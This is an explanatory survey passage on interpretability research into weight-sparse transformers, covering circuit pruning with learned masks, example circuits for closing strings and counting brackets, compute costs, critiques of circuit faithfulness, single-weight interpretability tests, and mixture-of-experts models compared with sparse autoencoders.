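One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than four times the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the sparsest group of models the team compared. Each entry still has an obvious meaning because it describes one pair of tokens.

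### Why few connections keep concepts apart

In the triangle example from the first section, two neurons store three features along directions that contain five nonzero numbers in total, so the network needs five weights to write the features and five to read them. If each feature had its own neuron, it would need only three weights to write them and three to read them. Training a dense network doesn't favor this arrangement, because the number of neurons is limited but the number of nonzero weights isn't. Under a limit on nonzero weights, giving each feature its own neuron leaves four more weights to use elsewhere. Extra neurons count toward that limit only through their connections.

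The same arithmetic discourages a network from spreading one concept over many channels. If one neuron writes a concept to a single channel and three later neurons read it, the concept uses four weights. If the concept were spread over ten channels, it would use forty weights, ten to write and thirty to read.

The limit on nonzero weights also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Rotating all the channels of a dense model need not change what it computes, but in a weight-sparse model the rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero, breaking the limit. This makes it more reasonable to expect a single channel to mean something, although a network with too few neurons may still do better by using the same neuron for several concepts.

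### Finding a circuit with learned masks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, a variable holds either a set or a string, and the model must follow its name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

Circuits in these models have unusually small parts. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single component's read from or write to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

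To find the circuit for a task, the researchers give every node an on/off switch, which they call a mask. Each switch depends on a learned number and is on when that number is positive. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only these numbers, to minimise:

loss on the task + c × number of nodes switched on

The constant c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Gradient descent has difficulty training an on/off switch, because a tiny change in the learned number usually doesn't flip the switch. The researchers therefore use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the switch's own.

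A node that is off takes its average activation over the whole training data. The same nodes are on or off for every prompt and token position. The final circuit is the smallest one found with a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

This search found much smaller circuits than the method described in the section on circuit analysis, which ranks nodes by gradient-based estimates of their importance. It also takes more work, since the researchers ran 256 searches with different settings for each combination of model and task. They then scaled and shifted the circuit's output scores to correct its confidence, and they say it isn't clear whether this step is justified in general.

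Replacing a node's value with its average over the training data also catches nodes that patching between paired prompts can miss. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching a node that carries the name leaves its value unchanged, so the node looks unnecessary. Replacing the value with its average would remove the name and raise the loss, so the search would keep the node. In early experiments, patching between paired prompts gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

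### Sixteen times fewer edges

In their main comparison, Gao and colleagues used a weight-sparse model and a dense model that predict Python code equally well. They pruned both in the same way for each task and averaged the number of edges in the resulting circuits. The weight-sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges, and the ratio was roughly the same whether the circuits had to reach a low task loss or a higher one was allowed.

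They also ran the opposite test, ablating only the circuit. Performance on the task collapsed, even though the circuits contain a tiny fraction of the nodes. The circuits are therefore necessary as well as sufficient by the definitions in the section on circuit analysis. A LessWrong post that replicated the main results, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), disputes whether this shows that the model computes its answers through these circuits (see the next section).

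The 16-fold figure probably overstates how much simpler the computation is. In a dense model, 100 neurons that read from the same 100 channels have 10,000 edges, because every weight is nonzero. If only 1% of those weights were nonzero, the same 200 nodes would have 100 edges. Much of the drop in edges could therefore come from the missing weights, as in the clustered networks of the previous section. The search also removes only nodes, so a dense circuit keeps every tiny weight between its nodes, including those not needed for the task. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

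The choice of units also puts the dense model at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues count individual neurons in their comparison, but they also count reads and writes of residual channels, which have no special status in a dense model. Neither do the MLP output coordinates that made circuits about 100 times larger in the work of Arora and colleagues. The dense model might have done considerably better in more suitable coordinates.

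The smaller count is still useful, whatever the reason for it, because a person who wants to check every connection in a circuit has fewer to check.

### More zeros or more width

Making a model sparser without changing its width gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The experiments used models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of roughly ten million to a billion weights in total.

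Suppose a layer connects 1,000 channels to 1,000 neurons with 10,000 nonzero weights, or ten per neuron on average. Doubling both widths while keeping 10,000 nonzero weights reduces the average to five, which makes each neuron easier to interpret. The wider layer also has four times as many places to put them, and it can still do anything the narrower one could by leaving the new neurons unconnected. But ordinary hardware processes the zeros too, so the wider layer takes about four times the compute.

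More training data improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. Limiting the number of active neurons improved the combination of prediction and circuit size up to a point, after which stricter limits made it worse. Weight sparsity alone also made residual stream activations more concentrated, with many values near zero and a few large ones.

### How one model closes a string

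The clearest circuit is the one for quotation marks. In the task's prompts, the string begins just after an opening parenthesis, as in a print command, and the model treats the parenthesis and quotation mark as one token. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) uses five residual channels to describe how it works.

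The embedding marks single quotes in one channel and double quotes in another. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels into a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote, and a quote-type classifier, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.

In layer 10, an attention head uses the two signals to copy the type of quote to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the better they match, the more of that earlier token's value it copies. Here the key comes from the quote detector and the value from the classifier. The query is the same at the end of every string, so the head always attends to a quote.

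Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let the classifier be 1 at a double quote, −1 at a single quote and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the match between query and key scores 6 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 50 other tokens. The share of attention that goes to the quote is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 50) ≈ 0.89

so the head's output is 0.89 if the string began with a double quote and −0.89 if it began with a single one. The head writes this to a residual channel, and the output layer turns a positive value into a closing double quote and a negative value into a closing single quote.

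The head needs the detector to find the quote and the classifier to copy the quote's type.

Gao and colleagues tested how well the description of the query holds outside the task. Fixing the query at a constant value on all kinds of Python code raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. Variation in the query therefore accounts for a small but measurable part of what the head does elsewhere.

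The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel to the rest of the model. The other 32 presumably matter on other text or do very little. Some nodes, but not all, keep the same meaning across the whole training set. For example, the channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this channel because it was a good example.

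The circuit as a whole is also a favourable case. The researchers chose three tasks to study by hand because the circuits looked simple, then spent about a day on each, including time removing leftover nodes that the automatic search had missed. The string circuit comes from an older model with 118 million parameters that the team trained by a slightly different method, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes released with the code.

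### A mistake predicted from a circuit

In another task, the model must predict whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. The answer depends on whether the list is nested inside another list, so the model needs to track nesting depth.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into a single bracket detector. This head has a query close to zero, so it attends equally to every token so far and outputs the detector's average over them. A head in layer 4 then turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. A learned constant, called an attention sink, absorbs the head's attention unless the average passes a threshold. If it does, the model closes two brackets.

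An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. The table uses invented numbers. Its detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and its threshold is 0.07.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Brackets the model closes | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
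| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | 2 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues found both errors in the model with nothing ablated. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the model to close a flat list with two brackets instead of one. As nested lists grew longer, the activation that represents depth shrank and the model became less likely to close them correctly, until the wrong answer was more likely than the right one.

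This is better evidence for the mechanism than a good ablation score, because the search fitted the circuit to the task's prompts, whereas the researchers predicted these errors on inputs the search had not used. Predicting them required knowing how the circuit computes depth, not just which nodes are important.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to weight-sparse training. It may mean that dense models estimate depth in a similar way, but they could also lose track of a long list for some other reason.

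The bracket circuit is more complex than its diagram, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. To simplify it, the researchers removed an attention layer that seemed only to amplify the depth signal, and strengthened the signal by hand to compensate. When they replaced that layer's contribution with a multiple of the earlier signal, the loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted it. They warn that rescaling nodes can hide superposition. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them.

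The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. When the code assigns a value to the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the value's token. When the name appears again later, a head in layer 6 attends to a token carrying the same name and copies the type from it. The two heads use seven channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues call this account a rough outline, and doubt that anyone could easily work out this circuit or the bracket circuit without examples of the task.

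### What a readable node still leaves unexplained

Even in these models, many nodes are polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. A concept may be spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though Gao and colleagues say this happens much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little sharing among small groups of nodes may work better for the network. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, with thousands of neurons per layer compared with the millions of latents in a large sparse autoencoder.

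A label such as "bracket depth" also leaves out what the size of the activation means. To test how much size matters, the team replaced each node's activation with either a high or a low value. Many circuits still worked, but the results were noisy. The depth channel needs three values (outside a list, in a flat list, in a nested list), and some attention keys grow steadily along the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens.

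Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made its circuits larger, but their nodes generally did better on this test, becoming easier to reduce to two values. Circuit size is therefore an incomplete measure of how easy a model is to understand, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Why the models are expensive

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors can't easily skip multiplications by zero, even though a model with one weight in 1,000 nonzero should need only about a thousandth of the multiplications of a dense model the same size.

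A GPU's fastest circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units that can pick out individual weights. The flexible units would have to skip about 94% of the work to match the faster circuits, and Gao and colleagues found that in practice they were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

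Sparse weights can speed up only part of training. For each weight matrix, training needs one multiplication to compute the layer's output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how every weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weights, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. If all three take the same time on dense hardware, training would be only three times faster even if the first two took no time. The team's code didn't get even that speedup, because it processed the zeros as ordinary numbers. Many neurons also stopped responding to any input during training, which wasted part of the compute.

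Better software could make sparse models more efficient to train, but Gao and colleagues argue that it can't make them as efficient as dense models. Even a chip designed for sparse weights would need space for the wiring that carries each weight to the right place, which would leave less space for arithmetic.

Research on faster sparse computation has continued, mostly for other purposes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices*, report that with about half the weights at zero, no existing program for sparse multiplication on GPUs was faster than the dense version. They propose a faster program, but it only speeds up running a trained model and is meant for much milder sparsity. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026)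 tested several patterns of zeros on a small Nvidia device. Patterns that allowed zeros almost anywhere were slower than dense computation, even with most weights at zero.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with speedups of up to 20.5% in running and 21.9% in training models with billions of parameters. But these speedups vary with the text, which suggests they come from sparse activations rather than the fixed zero weights used in weight-sparse training. A speedup of about a fifth would also offset little of the 100-fold or greater increase in compute that weight-sparse training requires.

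Limiting activations may be easier to scale than limiting weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a limited number of MLP neurons can be active at once. The main version scored 0.866 on an automated test of neuron descriptions, and a moderate increase in width offset the effect of extreme sparsity on the loss. However, activation sparsity doesn't reduce the number of connections to each neuron.

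Researchers can also start with a dense model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. A later section describes two examples, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

Besides the compute that larger models need, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still list this as unsolved. The 20 tasks are also very simple. A circuit for a complicated behaviour in a more capable model could have far too many single-weight edges for a person to follow, and Gao and colleagues expect that automated tools might be necessary. They add that capable models might do some things in ways that have no simple description.

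### Whole tasks in a small model, or single prompts in a large one

An attribution graph (see the section on circuit analysis) explains one response to one prompt, while the string-closing circuit covers every prompt in its task. In his Alignment Forum summary, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) calls such circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". However, the search fits each circuit to a single task, and the same nodes may do other things on other code.

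A weight-sparse circuit also explains more of each step than an attribution graph does. Every node and edge in the string circuit is part of the model itself, so the circuit has no transcoder latents or error nodes. Its quote detector explains why the head attends to the opening quote, which an attribution graph with fixed attention patterns would leave out.

The drawback is that the circuits belong to a model built for the purpose. Ameisen and colleagues could study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, whereas Gao and colleagues have only preliminary results on adapting their method to explain an existing dense model. The sparse models are also far less capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gao hopes to reach roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and to use the resulting model to learn how language models work in general. In a comment on Gao's post, Daniel Kokotajlo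 asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve many more than two neurons and two attention channels.

The value of such a model depends on whether dense models work in similar ways. Gao and colleagues have some indirect evidence that they do. Their sparse models predict poorly on largely the same tokens as dense models, and the match is about as close as between two dense models with different random seeds. But two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so the team also trained sparse models with connections, called bridges, to a dense model in order to compare their internal activations directly.

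Dense models may also be easier to interpret than proponents of weight sparsity assume. Arora and colleagues found fairly small circuits of ordinary neurons, and Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, makes a bolder claim, reported in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautions that knowing a neuron's main meaning may not fully explain what it does, since its effect can depend on which other neurons are active. Those combinations are easier to trace in a weight-sparse model because each neuron has few connections.

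## Whether circuits from weight-sparse models show what the model does

The circuits in the previous section come from a search that switches off nearly every node in a model and keeps the few that can still do a task. The resulting network is much smaller and may do the task differently from the full model. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, Drori repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues and found several circuits that worked differently from the models they came from.

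### Repeating the experiments on short stories

Drori trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a dataset of simple English stories. Three of the models were weight-sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero, and one was dense. He followed the original training and pruning methods closely, but his tasks used ordinary language instead of Python code:

- **Pronouns:** continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and "when mia was at the park," with "she".
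- **Two names:** continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun that matches the first name.
- **Question marks:** decide whether a short sentence ends with a full stop or a question mark.

In both tasks with names, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss, as Gao and colleagues had reported. In the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

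The 16-fold figure in the previous section counts edges, so it may partly reflect the fact that most of the sparse model's weights are zero. Drori counted nodes instead, so zero weights alone don't explain why his circuits were smaller. However, his comparison is less controlled, because his models had different numbers of nonzero weights, ranging from 0.5 million to 1.4 million, with the most in the dense model.

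The circuits were also readable. In the two-name task, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. It copies a signal that is negative for male names and positive for female ones, and a positive signal makes "him" less likely.

When searching for circuits, Gao and colleagues froze each switched-off node at its average activation. Drori set it to zero instead, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on Drori's post reported generally finding the opposite. Drori later wrote that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of about 10.

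### Four mismatches between circuit and model

The search can find a circuit even for a task that makes no sense. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

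The model presumably represents the gender of the name in both cases, so the search only has to find a path from that information to two arbitrary words. Earlier studies found that switching off parts of a network could give good results on image tasks even when the weights were random. One commenter objected that although a search through enough random parts will eventually find one that works, this doesn't make working parts uninformative. The threefold difference in size partly supports that objection, since it was easier to find a circuit for the real task. But a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence on its own, and researchers could use nonsense tasks as a baseline, as they use random networks to check sparse autoencoder scores.

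A circuit can also omit a step that the model relies on. The pronoun circuit gets its information from one attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit includes none of the nodes that determine where the head attends, so in the circuit the head gives every token equal attention. The circuit still works because the nodes the head copies from are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words.

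Suppose the prompt has eight tokens, and the copied value is 1 at a female name, −1 at a male name and 0 elsewhere. Equal attention produces 1/8 or −1/8, which is small but has the right sign. Someone who read only this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name. Using average activations instead of zeros wouldn't prevent this mistake, because constant queries and keys still give every token the same score and therefore equal attention.

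Some nodes have a different meaning in the full model than in the circuit. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node responds to the gender of the first name and adjusts the probability of "him" accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name. A node in the question-mark circuit identifies questions, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. A third node differs less. It is negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model, so it separates the two groups in both, but with the zero point shifted.

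The final mismatch appeared on new prompts. Drori fitted the two-name circuits only to prompts with names of different genders. On those prompts, matching the pronoun to the first name always gives the same answer as choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

| Prompt | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name | Correct |
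|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her | him |

Drori ran the search 100 times on his model with 3,072 residual channels, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender prompts, which means they contained only the rule based on the second name. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those prompts and 0.89 on the original kind.

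The full model must therefore rely mainly on the first name. The drop from 0.89 to 0.81 could reflect a small contribution from the second name, so some of the failed circuits may have isolated a real but minor part of the mechanism. Anyone who took them for the whole mechanism would still be badly misled. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would fix this particular problem, but only because Drori already knew which two rules to separate.

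The bracket-counting circuit in the previous section did better on new inputs, because it correctly predicted errors that the full model made.

### Why removing the circuit doesn't settle the question

Gao and colleagues also showed that their models failed the tasks when the circuit's nodes were removed. The nodes therefore probably matter to the full model, but they may have a different role there than in the circuit. For example, a node could supply a constant that later layers need in the full model, but carry the gender of a name in the pruned one. Removing that node would impair both models, so the test can't tell the two roles apart.

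In a related test, Drori ranked all the nodes by how much the task loss rose when he ablated each one alone, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at scored poorly. However, many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all text and had no obvious meaning. He suspects that they mostly keep later activations in their normal range, so he isn't convinced that leaving them out makes a circuit unfaithful.

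Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, replacing any supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its activation on other, randomly chosen text shouldn't harm the behaviour. Activations with the same supposed meaning should also be interchangeable. For example, if a neuron supposedly detects string variables, swapping its activation on one string variable for its activation on another shouldn't matter. In early experiments, the requirement for irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than the test with average activations, and interchangeability held for only some tasks.

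They nevertheless argue that freezing nodes at their averages is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because the unusual states this can cause in later layers should harm performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but the search tries many combinations and keeps those with the lowest loss, so it will favour the rare ones in which an unusual state happens to help.

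### Two ways to get the right answer with too few nodes

One way depends on LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before later parts of the model use it. Roughly, it divides the vector by its size. Switching off most nodes makes the vector smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains.

The numbers in this table are invented. In the full model, ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the correct answer, and the whole vector has length 50. The circuit keeps two of the ten nodes, and its vector has length 5.

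| Network | Signal for the correct answer | Divided by | Signal after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Circuit | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Circuit with the full model's scale | 2 | 50 | 0.04 |

The circuit appears to favour the correct answer twice as strongly as the full model, although it has only a fifth of the relevant nodes. Drori confirmed that pruning shrank the vector entering the final LayerNorm, so the LayerNorm amplifies the remaining signal more. The same amplification could strengthen the weak signal from a head that attends equally to every token. Gao and colleagues also scale and shift the circuit's output scores, which could further compensate for a weak signal.

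The other way is for the effects of ablated nodes to cancel. A commenter who works on breaking a model's weights into simpler components described seeing this when pruning other kinds of graphs. Suppose one node outside the circuit adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and another subtracts 3. Both matter, because ablating either alone would change the score by 3, but ablating them together leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit appears complete without them. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find sets of important nodes whose effects cancel and leave them out of the circuit.

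Both problems could also distort the comparison with dense models. Drori's weight-sparse models had at least eight times as many residual channels as his dense one, so the search had many more combinations to try. This may have made it easier to find small but unfaithful circuits in the sparse models. The dense circuits may be unfaithful too, so correcting the search could shrink or widen the gap between sparse and dense models.

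### Fixing the scales, or ablating fewer nodes

The direct fix for the LayerNorm problem is to run the full model first, save the number each LayerNorm divides by, and use those numbers when running the circuit. With this change, Drori found that circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, as expected if the amplification had been compensating for missing nodes.

The larger circuits weren't always more faithful. Fixing the scales made the two-name circuits do better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels. Drori was surprised that it made them do worse in the model with 1,024 channels. He notes that he tuned the search settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected every run. He still thinks fixing the scales is right in principle, because it blocks one known shortcut.

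To detect cancellation, the commenter proposes ablating a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them together. In the example with effects of 3 and −3, a random subset will often include only one of the two nodes. The score then changes by 3, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

A stricter version uses an adversary, a second search for the subset whose ablation does the most harm. The circuit passes only if it still works when the worst subset found is ablated. The commenter says that this also removes the need to fix the LayerNorm scales. If the search could pick a different subset for each prompt, it could exploit small random effects to make even a faithful circuit fail, so the commenter's team makes it pick one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

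*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses adversarial ablation for a different problem, splitting a small language model's weights into components, and reports a large improvement over an earlier method that used random ablation. This result shows that adversarial ablation works on a language model, but not how large the circuits in weight-sparse models would be under this stricter test.

Methods that rank nodes may be less prone to both shortcuts than methods that search for the set with the lowest loss. Drori therefore expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his pruned circuits, but he says someone should check. Attribution graphs can still be wrong for other reasons, for example when a cross-layer transcoder skips intermediate steps.

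Researchers still score circuits by removing everything else. In the activation-sparse model of *Sparse Transformer*, a circuit of 11 neurons gave "eat" 95% of its original probability after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The researchers chose which neurons to add by how well the circuit reproduced this one prediction with every other neuron set to zero, so the procedure can produce the same kinds of error. They also forced a neuron linked to hunger to a strongly negative value, which made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. This supports their label for that neuron, but it doesn't show that the other ten are enough to explain the prediction.

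Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm and thinks his results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile. He proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the circuit search to satisfy it, and then checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. His evidence comes from two-layer models and from circuits found with zero ablation, so it doesn't directly refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand.

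### Testing single weights without choosing a task

Another approach is to test whether individual weights have a simple purpose on all kinds of text, without using circuits. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) does this for two weight-sparse and two dense models by ablating one weight at a time and leaving the rest of the model running. This avoids both shortcuts, because removing one weight barely changes the size of the residual stream and there is no set of ablated nodes whose effects could cancel.

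For each weight, they record the passages where ablating it changes the model's predictions most. They show those passages to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule, such as "the token is a digit", is a short Python function that looks at the current token and its neighbours.

To score a rule, they ablate the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measure how much of the damage this undoes:

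recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight ablated everywhere − normal loss)

They then keep the weight active only where the rule does not apply. The same formula now gives the inverse, which should be close to 0. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse.

Suppose ablating a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it active only on digits reduces that rise to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it active on everything except digits leaves a rise of 0.00036, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A rule that applied to a random half of the tokens would score about 0.5. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens.

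The best of 100 rules may fit the original passages by luck, so the researchers score it again on ten separate samples of new text. They call a weight robustly interpretable if its rule passes on new text and its score stays clearly above an uninterpretable weight's score across samples. Among nonzero weights, 15.0% met this standard in the Python model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one of Drori's weight-sparse story models. The figure was 1.5% in Drori's dense story model and 0.4% in Pythia 70M, a small dense model trained on general text.

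The paper's abstract gives higher figures. In one version, 12 to 31% of weights in sparse models are interpretable, and in the version for the ICML conference, 17 to 35% are, compared with 5 to 9% in dense models. These ranges can't be the robust rates, since both upper limits are more than twice the highest robust rate of 15.0%. They most likely count weights whose rule passes without the extra requirement that the score hold up across samples. That requirement lowers the rates for all four models but removes nearly all of the apparent successes in the dense ones. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights was stable across samples, compared with about 85–90% in the sparse models.

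The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they were trained on the same text. The Python model's rate may be too low. Its training data isn't public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used ordinary Python code from a public dataset. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, the model's activations on ordinary Python code were hard to interpret because the code contains many words that weren't in the model's training data.

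Changing which of four language models wrote the rules also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the tested models stayed the same. The order is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

The test may also favour sparse models because it examines each weight separately. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so few of them have much effect alone. Rules for weights with tiny effects are less reliable. A group of weights in a dense model could have a simple purpose that the test would miss.

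In sparse models, looking at individual weights can add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in Drori's sparse story model is most active on speech verbs such as "whispered". Among its 20 most influential input weights, six matter on speech verbs, seven matter at punctuation, and three matter on words such as "believed", where they reduce the neuron's activation. Not every weight in these groups passed the test, and the rule for a weight linked to "would" and "could" scored only 0.27.

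A rule can describe when a weight matters without explaining what the weight does. From the rule "the token is a digit", a reader can't tell whether the weight makes another digit more or less likely, or which later neurons use its effect. The rules also can't use tokens more than eight positions back or test for meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. These limits affect even the string-closing circuit, where one weight makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing the rule to use earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83. A weight that depended on a quotation mark much further back could still fail the test, even if a person could easily describe the weight's purpose.

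## Sparse experts compared with sparse autoencoders

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its sub-networks on each token. This built-in sparsity is far more efficient than setting most weights to zero, and many large language models already use it to save compute. If it also made the models' parts interpretable, researchers could study those parts without training an SAE for every layer. Several groups have tested whether it does by scoring the units of expert models the same way as SAE latents.

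### One wide layer with most of its neurons off

The experts take the place of the MLP in a transformer layer, and each one is a small MLP with its own weights. A router multiplies the token's residual stream vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, then keeps the k highest scores. A softmax turns these into positive weights that add up to 1. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is the weighted sum:

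output = ω₁E₁(x) + ω₂E₂(x) + … + ω_M E_M(x)

The weight ω is zero for every expert that the router didn't choose.

An expert's output is its output matrix W multiplied by its neurons' activations z. Because ω is a single number, multiplying the output by it has the same effect as multiplying the activations by it. The matrices can then go side by side and the activations end to end:

output = [W₁ W₂ … W_M] × (ω₁z₁, ω₂z₂, …, ω_M z_M)

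This is the formula for one ordinary, very wide MLP. If there are eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and two run on each token, the MLP has 16,384 neurons, at least 12,288 of which are zero. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* to argue that expert models suit interpretability because, like SAEs, they are wide and sparsely activated.

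Sparse experts only partly resemble an SAE, because a router turns on whole blocks of neurons, while an SAE turns on individual latents. Nearly every neuron in a chosen block may be active, and those neurons can still be polysemantic.

The experts also write to the same coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose a neuron in one expert detects French and adds (1, 1) to two coordinates, while a neuron in another expert detects brackets and adds (1, −1) to the same two. Each neuron has one meaning, but both coordinates respond to French and to brackets.

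### Superposition in toy experts

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that running only some neurons on each input would reduce superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this prediction by adding a router to the kind of toy network Elhage and colleagues had used. Each network had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The dense network had all 20 dimensions in one block, and the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

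The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts stored fewer. The expert networks stayed close to one feature per dimension, the level at which features don't need to share dimensions. The dense network also reconstructed its inputs better at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. This suggests that the expert networks had less superposition partly because they stored less.

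Because every network had the same total size, this design also doesn't test the main reason for that prediction, which is that a model running only a fraction of its neurons can have more of them for the same amount of computation. Chaudhari and colleagues came closer to testing this in tiny networks with two or three features. As they added experts of a fixed size, the average loss fell and experts more often gave a feature its own direction.

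The features-per-dimension measure may exaggerate the trend in the larger networks. It averages over experts using their routing weights and then divides by k, which was 1, 2 and 5 in the three expert networks. If the routing weights already sum to 1, as the paper's definition implies, the extra division lowers the result for networks with more experts.

Experts don't automatically specialise in clean features either. In 100 networks with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition, and 387 had only one, even though each had ten dimensions. When all features were equally important, every expert stored all its features in superposition.

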